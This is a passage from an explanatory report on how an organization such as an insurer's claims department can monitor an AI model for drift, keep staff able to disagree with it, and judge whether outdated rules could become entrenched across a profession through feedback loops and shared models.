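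| Changed | Changed | Both have moved, or experts have picked up the model's new habits | How someone who does not use the model values the same claims |
| Unchanged | Unchanged, but disagreement rises on fresh claims | New kinds of claim | Which facts in the new claims the rules ignore |

Changing a minor component may cause faults in retrieval. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) warns that replacing the program that turns documents into searchable numbers, even with a newer version of the same program, can make searches worse while the service appears to work normally.

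### When to act

The department should set its alarm threshold before it sees the results, because a manager who likes the model could otherwise find reasons to delay acting. If the first round found 22 disagreements among 435 claims, 37 or more in a later round of the same size would be a statistically significant rise. With four rounds a year, chance alone could produce such an alarm in up to about one year in ten, so the department should first repeat the test.

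An overall threshold can miss serious changes in a small group. If rural claims are a tenth of the total and disagreement about them jumps from 5 to 30 per cent, the overall rate rises only to 7.5 per cent, or about 33 claims, which is too few to trigger the alarm. Kaplan found something similar in a preliminary test, where a combined score over seven kinds of behaviour did not change even though two of them clearly had. The department should therefore test extra rural claims and give them their own threshold. A single offer that breaks the law should prompt action whatever the totals are.

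When the supplier caused the drift, the organization may be able to fix it by returning to an earlier version or rewriting the instructions. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio runs its test tasks on a new model, rewrites the instructions for those that fail and repeats this until all pass. Its first migration took a couple of months, and the method cut this to a couple of weeks. As with planned updates, whether an answer passes should depend on current assessors' standards, not on agreement with the old model.

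### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires monitoring of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the system's developer, must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Organizations that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and serious incidents.

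Under the Act, developers of a high-risk system that continues to learn after release must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. A claims model retrained every year on settlements that followed its own advice would create a feedback loop of this kind, although lawyers might dispute whether yearly retraining by staff counts as continuing to learn.

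The high-risk list includes recruitment, admission to education, and pricing for life and health insurance. It would cover a program like the one at St George's, but it does not appear to cover the settlement of car-injury claims, so the imaginary department's monitoring would be voluntary. Even for listed uses, the duties concern safety, rights and performance, so a provider could meet them with a model that applies a lawful but outdated standard as intended.

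These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Facchini argues that regulators should require a new audit whenever a model changes, instead of at fixed intervals, and that every response should identify the version that produced it. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, but none of the suppliers Facchini studied promised a full year's notice of changes. An organization that buys access to a model could ask for notice and version records in its contract without waiting for a law.

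## Keeping staff who can disagree with the model

Overruling, updating and monitoring the model all require someone who can tell when it is wrong. The claims department needs panel assessors who might value a neck injury differently from the model, and experts who can answer its probe set without relying on the model. If younger assessors learn the trade mainly by reading the model's recommendations, the department could keep all its review procedures but have nobody left who disagrees with the model enough to use them.

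### March's model of organizational learning

A well-known argument for keeping dissenters comes from a computer simulation in March's (1991) *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. March distinguishes using what an organization already knows (exploitation) from searching for something better (exploration). Exploitation brings results sooner and more reliably, so organizations tend to shift towards it, which March thinks can ruin them in the long run.

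The simulated world has 30 dimensions, and the program sets each at random to 1 or −1. One dimension might stand for whether a late visit to the doctor means a slight injury. Each of the organization's 50 members has a belief about every dimension, with 0 for no opinion. Their first beliefs are random, so on average they know nothing. The organization also has a code, which represents its procedures, norms and rules. The code starts at 0 on every dimension.

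In each period, wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts the code's opinion with probability p₁, the rate of socialization. If p₁ is 0.9, someone who disagrees with the code has one chance in ten of still disagreeing after one period, and one in 1,000 after three. If p₁ is 0.1, the chance of still disagreeing after three periods is 73 per cent.

The code also changes to match people who know more than it does. The program picks out everyone whose beliefs match reality on more dimensions than the code's do. Where most of this superior group disagree with the code, the code adopts their view with probability

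1 − (1 − p₂)^k,

where p₂ is the code's learning rate and k is the number who disagree with the code minus the number who don't. If four disagree and one agrees, k is 3, and a p₂ of 0.5 gives an 87.5 per cent chance of change.

Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly. People copy the code, and the code is updated to match the better-informed people, so mistakes spread in both directions. March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings.

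Eventually everyone shares the code's beliefs, right or wrong, and if the membership is fixed, nothing changes after that. The organization ends up with more knowledge if people learn slowly from the code, especially if the code learns quickly from them. Conforming helps each person at first, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member. But the code "can learn only from individuals who deviate from it", so if everyone conforms early, some correct beliefs disappear before the code has picked them up.

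In March's simulation, a mixture of fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) and slow learners (p₁ = 0.1) ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, although the fast learners knew more while the simulation ran. March points out that nobody has an obvious personal incentive to learn slowly. A claims assessor who keeps their own views might look worse than their colleagues for years, particularly if managers score staff by how often they agree with the model.

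### Newcomers and a changing world

March then added turnover. In each period, every person had a probability p₃ of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Turnover lowered the average person's knowledge, because newcomers knew less than the people they replaced. When people conformed to the code slowly, turnover also left the code less accurate after 20 periods, but when they conformed quickly, moderate turnover made it more accurate, because a few newcomers were right about something the code had wrong.

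Turnover mattered most when the world changed. March gave each dimension a 2 per cent chance of reversing in every period and set both learning rates at 0.5. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance, because once everyone agreed, there were no differing beliefs for the code to learn from. With 10 per cent turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate. March warns that hiring people whose beliefs already match the code would greatly reduce this benefit.

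Rodan's *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (2005) extended the simulation using March's original program. In an unchanging world, knowledge peaked at a turnover of about 1 per cent per period. The gain over having no turnover averaged 8 per cent there and 42 per cent in a changing world. The best rate was about ten times as high when people learned quickly from the organizational code as when they learned slowly. A simulated period has no fixed length, so an organization can't use these rates as annual staffing targets.

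Rodan also let people experiment by changing a belief at random. This helped most when they could experiment on any subject. Allowing experiments only on subjects the code didn't cover achieved little, and with fast learners in an unchanging world this rule blocked all but about one attempt in 150. A claims department would impose a similar rule if it let assessors use their own judgment only when the model had no recommendation, and a language model can produce a recommendation for almost any claim.

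### Treating the captured model as the code

March's simulation can be extended to captured judgment by treating the model as the organization's code, but this extension is not one of March's findings.

| In March's simulation | In the claims department |
|---|---|
| A dimension of reality | A fact, such as how long late claimants take to recover |
| The code | The captured model and its 200 rules |
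| Socialization rate, p₁ | How readily assessors adopt the model's view |
| Code's learning rate, p₂ | How readily the department changes the model when better-informed assessors disagree |
| Turnover, p₃ | The share of assessors whom newcomers replace |

The comparison works only for factual beliefs, because a norm such as fair compensation has no true value for the code to match.

A captured model has an advantage over March's code because it starts with experienced people's beliefs instead of none. Suppose it starts out right about everything and nobody updates it, so p₂ is zero. If each fact has a 2 per cent chance of reversing per period, the model will be right about 72 per cent of facts after 20 periods and 56 per cent after 50, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

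A department that does update its model may have trouble finding anyone to learn from. Ruth's trainees heard her opinion when they asked for it, but the model's figure appears beside every claim. A newcomer from a rival insurer who doubts the two-week rule might see the model apply it fifty times in a month and stop doubting it before the panel next meets. In March's terms, p₁ is very high, so the panel could receive no proposals even if it is eager to change rules.

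If the department hires no newcomers, it loses its other source of different beliefs, and the revision gap would not show this loss. In the formula for the claims department, only newcomers drop rules, so without hiring, the department would still follow all 200 rules after ten years even if it had no model. The gap for an unreviewed model would then be zero instead of 0.26, although the model would be just as outdated.

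March's program always correctly identifies the people who are better informed than the code. A real department can do this only by checking people's judgments against outcomes, and may otherwise listen to whoever has been there longest. When Rodan used seniority instead of accuracy to choose who shapes the code, organizations in a changing world learned steadily less. The claims department could choose panel members partly by how closely their recent estimates of recovery time matched the medical records.

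### Knowledge that passes only between people

In March's simulation, people learn from one another only through the code. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) lets them learn from each other directly and includes tacit knowledge, which nobody can write into the code. Tacit knowledge spreads only through direct contact, as a review of such simulations explains in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* (Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey, 2018).

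If Ruth can tell from a phone call that a claimant is playing down their pain, a trainee might learn to do the same by sitting beside her, but wouldn't learn it from her skill file alone. Fine-tuning may capture some judgment that experts can't put into words, as it did at Bridgewater, but a trainee who sees only the model's answers still has to work out the reasoning behind them.

Carley's *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (1992) simulates organizations in which people decide from their own experience and nobody has all the information. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover hurt hierarchies less, particularly when the task could not be split into separate parts. The damage depended on how much of the organization's memory lay in individuals and in the advice they gave one another. Turnover therefore does harm that can be overlooked in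 March's favourable result for newcomers. When an assessor who knew whom to ask about spinal injuries leaves, a newcomer with fresh ideas does not replace that knowledge.

People can also be too closely connected. Chanda and colleagues describe a simulation by Fang, Lee and Schilling in which semi-isolated groups with a moderate number of links between them performed best. A department might imitate this by letting one office work without the model and occasionally exchange staff with the others.

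### When disagreement does not help

Chanda and colleagues object that the simulation's results do not support the balance between exploration and exploitation that March recommends. In a stable world with March's settings, slower learning from the code always gave a better result, so the best policy was to explore as much as possible.

Chanda and colleagues rebuilt the simulation and varied how many of people's initial beliefs were correct. Slow learning was still best when people started with March's mixture of right and wrong beliefs, or a better one, but fast learning from the code worked better when many more of their beliefs were wrong. Organizations whose members started with moderate or good knowledge also ended up with more than twice as much knowledge as those whose members started with little.

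The objection is sound for the learning rates, but it does not apply to March's finding about turnover. With fast learners, moderate turnover gave better results than none or a great deal, and Rodan found the same pattern.

For the claims department, the objection means that how useful disagreement is depends on what the dissenters know. A newcomer who has settled claims elsewhere should be slow to adopt the model's views. One who knows nothing about injuries may do better learning from the model first, and the department would gain little by protecting their early opinions. The department therefore needs staff skilled enough to judge a claim correctly when the model does not.

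### Whether experts lose skill

The most direct evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those performed on AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent of the later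 ones (145 of 648).

The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill in the literature it searched, and noted that seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could explain the decline.

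A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies, some from before the doctors had an AI tool, some from while they used it and some from after the researchers removed it.

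| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, the inexperienced group did about as well after the tool was removed as before it was introduced. Three of the seven doctors in that group performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in skill.

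Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, in which case any loss of skill might be temporary. The Norwegian experts also got no measurable benefit from the tool, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Trainees may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, although it covered only six doctors.

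Spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from deciding what an injury is worth, and it is easier to tell afterwards who was right. An experiment by Vicente and Matute may be closer to the claims department's problem. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) recounts that about 81 per cent of participants in the experiment noticed errors in an AI system's biased recommendations, but participants kept following the recommendations and repeated the bias in their own judgments after the system was gone. An assessor may therefore notice that the two-week rule looks wrong and still apply it, even when the model is switched off.

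### Fewer beginners

Even if today's assessors keep their skills, the department will eventually need to replace them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the rest. This age group's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

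Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable shortfall. The economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that employment of experienced workers rose in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentorship. If that pattern continues, employers will pay more people for their tacit knowledge while fewer beginners have a chance to acquire it.

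Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management attributes young people's difficulties to a job market in which companies hire and fire little, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the shortfall kept growing long after interest rates peaked and is concentrated where AI does tasks in place of people. But they do not claim to have measured AI's effect, and they acknowledge that the shortfall shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller difference.

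Fairlie and Wu found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) that recent American graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or other groups. Both findings could be right if graduates who can't get jobs in exposed occupations find work elsewhere. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts were also ending, which fits Slok's description, but a general slowdown alone would not explain why hiring fell more in exposed occupations.

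Knowing why beginner hiring fell helps predict whether it will recover. Whatever the reason, a missing cohort of beginners is a problem for an organization that needs successors in ten years.

### Who pays for future experts

Lovett argues that a profession's experts are a shared resource, like a fishery. Each employer keeps all the savings from cutting junior jobs, but the resulting shortage of experts affects every employer that later wants to hire one. Employers used to train beginners because they needed someone to do the simple work, not because they planned to sustain the profession, so the training stops once AI does that work.

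An insurer might not train assessors on its own, because rivals can hire them once they qualify. Suppose an apprentice costs the claims department $60,000 more than their work is worth, and a trained assessor is later worth $100,000 more to an employer than their salary. If half of all apprentices leave for rivals as soon as they qualify, the department can expect a benefit of only $50,000 for its $60,000. It will not train anyone, although insurers as a group would gain $40,000 from each apprentice.

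Lovett expects that if employers began cutting junior jobs in 2023, a shortage of experienced staff would appear between 2030 and 2045. Until then, employers can hire people who trained before the cuts. People who still get junior jobs may also learn less if AI gives them answers before they have struggled with the problem.

Lovett predicts this but allows that the process varies by occupation. Professions with strict licensing and supervised practice, such as medicine, should be better protected than ones whose work divides easily into tasks for AI. Lovett also takes it as established that people's performance with AI differs from their ability without it. The Norwegian trial fits that claim for inexperienced doctors, whose improvement did not clearly last once the tool was removed. It does not support the further fear that using AI erodes existing skills. Customer support agents, by contrast,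 reportedly kept their gains when the assistant was unavailable.

### Four ways to preserve independent judgment

An organization can protect its staff's ability to disagree with the model in several ways. The evidence for these methods is mostly indirect and comes from simulations and medicine, so a claims department would have to treat any of them as a trial.

| Option | What it protects | What could defeat it |
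|---|---|---|
| Assessors decide some claims without the model | Practice, and a supply of valuations that don't come from the model | Assessors apply the model's rules from memory |
| Assessors record their own valuation before they see the model's | A view that they can compare with the model's and defend | Busy assessors enter a careless figure and then accept the model's |
| Outside reviewers take turns examining claims | Beliefs that current staff no longer hold | The reviewers' own employers use a similar model |
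| The department keeps apprenticeships | People who can review the model in ten years | Apprentices leave, or learn only from the model |

The Polish study suggests that the department should not expect too much from having assessors handle some claims without the model. After the AI tool arrived, the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it (648 of 1,382), and they found fewer adenomas in those examinations than before. But three months is a short time, and the Norwegian results suggest that a longer break from AI may allow any lost skill to return. The department could therefore give each assessor several consecutive months without the model, instead of one day a week. A colleague would need to check the offers made during those months so that claimants do not lose money because of the rota.

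Having staff record their own valuation before they see the model's costs less than having them value some claims without it, because the department can still use the model on every claim. Lovett argues that AI can build expertise when people make their own attempt and then have to question and justify the result, and cites research in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the way they worked with AI kept them actively involved. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that future studies examine whether similar techniques prevent skill loss.

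The department might require assessors to value one claim in ten before seeing the model's figure. With 5,000 claims a year and ten minutes per valuation, this would take about 83 hours a year. Assessors should also write a sentence explaining why whenever they replace their own figure with the model's. If their first valuations move steadily closer to the model's and claim outcomes don't justify the shift, the assessors are probably adopting the model's judgments, and the department needs to get independent opinions elsewhere.

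Outside reviewers can supply these opinions. Support for rotating them comes mainly from the simulations, in which newcomers help because they hold different beliefs, and from the life sciences, where outsiders wrote much of the influential work after a star scientist's death. The department should choose reviewers who have settled claims successfully elsewhere, because Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that ill-informed dissent is of little use. Reviewers who stay for years will come to share the department's assumptions, so each might serve for one year. Their objections also have to reach the panel, because even high reviewer turnover changes nothing if p₂ is zero.

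Apprenticeships are the only one of the four that produces new experts, but they are also the slowest and most expensive. A department that judges them by this year's output will usually find that the model does the same work for less. It should instead work out how many apprentices it must train to replace the assessors who can now review the model. If it needs four skilled reviewers in ten years and expects half of its apprentices to leave, it has to train eight. Several insurers could share the cost, or a professional body could require all of them to provide supervised practice, so that none would gain by leaving the training to rivals.

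Apprentices should also work on real claims early on. A decade ago, a first-year adjuster learned what a normal claim looks like by closing 40 simple ones. The department could reserve a similar number for each apprentice to settle without the model, discussing each offer with an experienced assessor before it goes out. The apprentice could then start using the model, with some experience of their own to help them question it.

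## Judging whether local entrenchment could become lasting lock-in

A claims department that keeps an outdated rule harms its own claimants, but other insurers can still do better. The $4,000 limit on minor neck injuries would become a lasting feature of the profession only if four conditions were met. Assessors would have to adopt the model's judgment as their own. The model would have to learn from those assessors, so that each confirmed the other. Most insurers would have to rely on the same source. No competitor, newcomer or better model could be able to displace that source.

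Laboratory experiments support the first step well. A mathematical model supports the second, but the evidence from real use is weak. Researchers have shown that different AI models make similar mistakes, but not that whole professions have come to share them. The last step is conjecture about future technology and who will control it.

### People absorb a model's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether an AI system can pass on a bias it learned from people. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time.

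The model exaggerated the bias because the participants' answers were inconsistent. If labels are random except that 53 per cent are "sad", the best guess for every group is "sad". When the researchers trained the model on labels like these, it chose "sad" every time. When they used accurate labels with the same small bias, the model's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. A claims model that must choose between two options, such as paying or refusing, could likewise turn a slight tendency among inconsistent assessors into a nearly fixed rule.

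Another 50 people then used the biased model. They judged each group of faces, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 50 per cent of the time before they started using the model, rising to 56 per cent while they used it and 61 per cent in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it.

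People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no such change. The model's bias was stronger than a person's, but believing that an answer came from an AI also influenced participants. They switched in 33 per cent of disagreements with the model and 11 per cent of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI system's, participants switched in 32 per cent of disagreements.

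The same process can improve judgment. In a task about moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants thought this algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one had, although both influenced them equally. Assessors may therefore underestimate how much a biased model has changed their views.

The sessions were short and the tasks unfamiliar, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts. Experienced people may also resist it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved towards what language models would have predicted, but Spiro found no significant influence from the models after accounting for the forecasts' movement towards the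 truth.

The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and it compared forecasts from just before the launch with those from a few months after. Metaculus forecasters are more accurate than the models in the study and eventually learn whether they were right, which gives them more protection than a claims assessor who never hears how a neck injury healed.

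### When the model learns from the same people

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that people and language models can trap each other in false beliefs. In its mathematical model, everyone estimates the same unknown quantity, such as how many weeks a neck injury takes to heal. In each round, everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and combines it with what they hear from others.

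A trust matrix records how much weight each participant gives to the confidence of every other. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, 1 means trusting it as much as one's own, and 0.1 means counting its confidence at a tenth. For one AI model and two assessors who never talk to each other, the matrix is:

| Who is listening | To the AI model | To assessor A | To assessor B |
|---|---|---|---|
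| AI model | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Assessor A | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Assessor B | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

Here λ₁ is how strongly the AI model learns from each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI model. With N participants in total, N − 1 of them are people. Their beliefs reach the AI model with weight λ₁ and come back to each of them with weight λ₂. After two rounds, the group's earlier confidence has returned to it multiplied by

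(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements gradually correct any mistake. If it is above 1, the echo grows with every cycle while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that in this second case the group never settles on exactly the right answer. In their simulations, every group found the truth at 0.9 and became confident in a false value at 1.1.

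With 100 people and one AI model, N is 101. If both trust levels are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. If both are 0.2, it is 4, and the group's old confidence comes back four times as large. If both are 0.05, it is 0.25, and the confidence that comes back soon fades.

Qiu and colleagues consider the threshold easy to reach but acknowledge that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the AI model did the same and gave each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, λ₂ would have to exceed 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI model more than their own evidence.

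The theorem also sets no minimum size for the error. If 100 people's first measurements are each off by about 10 per cent in unrelated directions, their average is typically off by only about 1 per cent, so the group could settle close to the truth. The danger is greater when everyone starts with the same mistake, as assessors trained by Ruth might, because averaging does not remove a shared error.

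If nobody retrains the claims model, λ₁ is zero and there is no feedback loop. The model's frozen judgment can still influence people, but their agreement cannot reinforce it. The loop starts when a department retrains the model on settlements that followed the model's advice, so careless updating could entrench a belief more firmly than not updating.

### If people know that the model repeats them

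The loop depends on people treating the model's advice as independent evidence. An assessor who believes in the two-week rule teaches it to the model, hears it back and counts it as a second opinion. If the assessor knows where the advice came from, they can discount the part that repeats their own view instead of treating it as independent.

The assumption that people's trust stays constant may also be wrong. Suppose 100 assessors use a model with both trust levels at 0.2, then learn that most of its training examples were settlements in which they had accepted its recommendation. If this lowers their trust in it to 0.04, the product falls from 4 to 100 × 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.8, which is below the threshold.

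However, an assessor may know that the model repeats the department's views but be unable to tell how much of a particular recommendation comes from them. The participants who underestimated the biased algorithm's influence would probably have discounted it too little. This is another reason to train the model mainly on valuations that people made without it.

The mathematical model also assumes that new measurements keep arriving and that there is a true value to find. Neither assumption holds for a norm such as fair compensation, so the theorem cannot show whether such a norm would become entrenched. For norms, Qiu and colleagues rely on simulations and records of real conversations.

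### Evidence from simulations and ChatGPT users

In the simulations, a small language model played 100 people with differing opinions on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that read all 100 opinions and announced a combined view. The simulated people then updated their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust the authority.

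On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one case they started out divided, averaging near the middle, and ended at about 0.9. This shows that the proposed loop can produce agreement on an extreme view. It is weak evidence about people, because the participants were language models instructed to trust the authority, and they received no new facts that could challenge their opinions.

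The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree, with related concepts close together, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

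The diversity of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. This difference doesn't fit well with the theory that using such models narrows people's ideas. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but acknowledge that this would not fully explain the difference.

They also looked for changes when the website switched to a new version of a model. If newer versions had learned from people whom older versions had influenced, each switch might speed up the loss of diversity. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. Other measures gave less consistent results for one of the three. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed towards lower diversity after the switches, but only two results were statistically significant.

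Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and are not certain why the declines occurred. The measure also tracks which subjects people raise, which may change even if their beliefs don't. An experiment that randomly altered the answers people received would be much more convincing.

### When many organizations use the same model

A bad rule could spread beyond one department if many insurers bought the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their theoretical example, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

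Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both used human evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the runner-up from a ranking that may contain mistakes. A separate evaluator would judge the candidates independently and might choose a good one whom the algorithm ranked last.

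The loss can be very small. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and human evaluators rank the best one first 57 per cent of the time, while the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, each firm would choose the algorithm. Together they would hire candidates worth 2.47 points on average, compared with 2.48 if both firms used human evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

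Losing the chance to compare insurers' decisions matters more for entrenchment than this loss of accuracy. If one insurer offers $4,000 and another offers $6,000 for the same kind of injury, a lawyer or regulator can ask why. If both use the same model, nobody sees a difference. March's organizational code similarly stops improving once everyone agrees with it. But a shared model can also spread a correction faster, because its supplier can fix a rule for every customer at once.

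Organizations can share part of a system without sharing all of it. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether shared components cause different systems to fail the same people. They divided the proportion of people whom every system failed by the proportion expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if two insurers each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of valid claims, both would be expected to refuse the same 1 per cent by chance. If both refuse the same 4 per cent, the score is 4.

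Training systems on the same data generally raised this score but hardly changed average accuracy, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects. In the image tests, systems built on a shared foundation model were less likely to fail the same people than systems trained from scratch. Two insurers might therefore differ more if each adapts the same general model using its own claims than if they train two models on the same experts' valuations.

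Separate models may still make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

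Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job, in which case rejecting them was not a mistake.

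*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would otherwise expect. Many models may get a hard question wrong for the same reason. Human assessors also agree for good and bad reasons, so agreement among insurers' models is best compared with agreement among the assessors they replaced. Spiro makes this kind of comparison for forecasting, where the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

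### The experts behind many models

A few companies now recruit experts for many AI developers at once. One of the best known is Mercor, whose co-founder Brendan Foody announced in November 2026 that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that leading AI laboratories and other businesses use the same network of experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure. Mercor says its network has more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

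These experts include doctors, lawyers and engineers, who teach models and grade their answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise pay of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

When hourly rates are advertised, the experts partly select themselves. A lawyer who can charge clients more than $400 an hour has little financial reason to apply, while one who is between jobs may have a strong reason. Neither the pay nor the size of the network shows how recruiters choose among applicants, or how many people set the standard for a particular task. Even in a network of five million members, a dozen assessors could have written most of the examples about neck injuries.

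The industry could make judgment more varied or more uniform. Foody expects businesses to train their own models from openly available ones, which could give each insurer a different model. But if the insurers all bought examples from the same assessors, the results of Bommasani and colleagues suggest the models might still fail the same claimants. A large and varied group of paid experts, however, might correct habits that one department's retiring assessors shared.

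A shared mistake is also easier to find in some professions than in others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds 208 of 923 occupations in which public tests of AI agents include five or more questions on at least one task. These include five of seven legal occupations but only 12 of 89 types of healthcare practitioner. Even where tests exist, a model can pass them while repeating a mistake shared by the experts who wrote the answers.

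A buyer could ask how many experts worked on its kind of case, where they trained, how often they disagreed and which other customers received their examples. Without this information, an insurer that switches suppliers for a second opinion may get the same experts' judgment again.

### How digital systems might preserve values

A norm that a whole profession shared for thirty years would still fall far short of value lock-in. The argument that values could last much longer concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, and the philosopher William MacAskill develops it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

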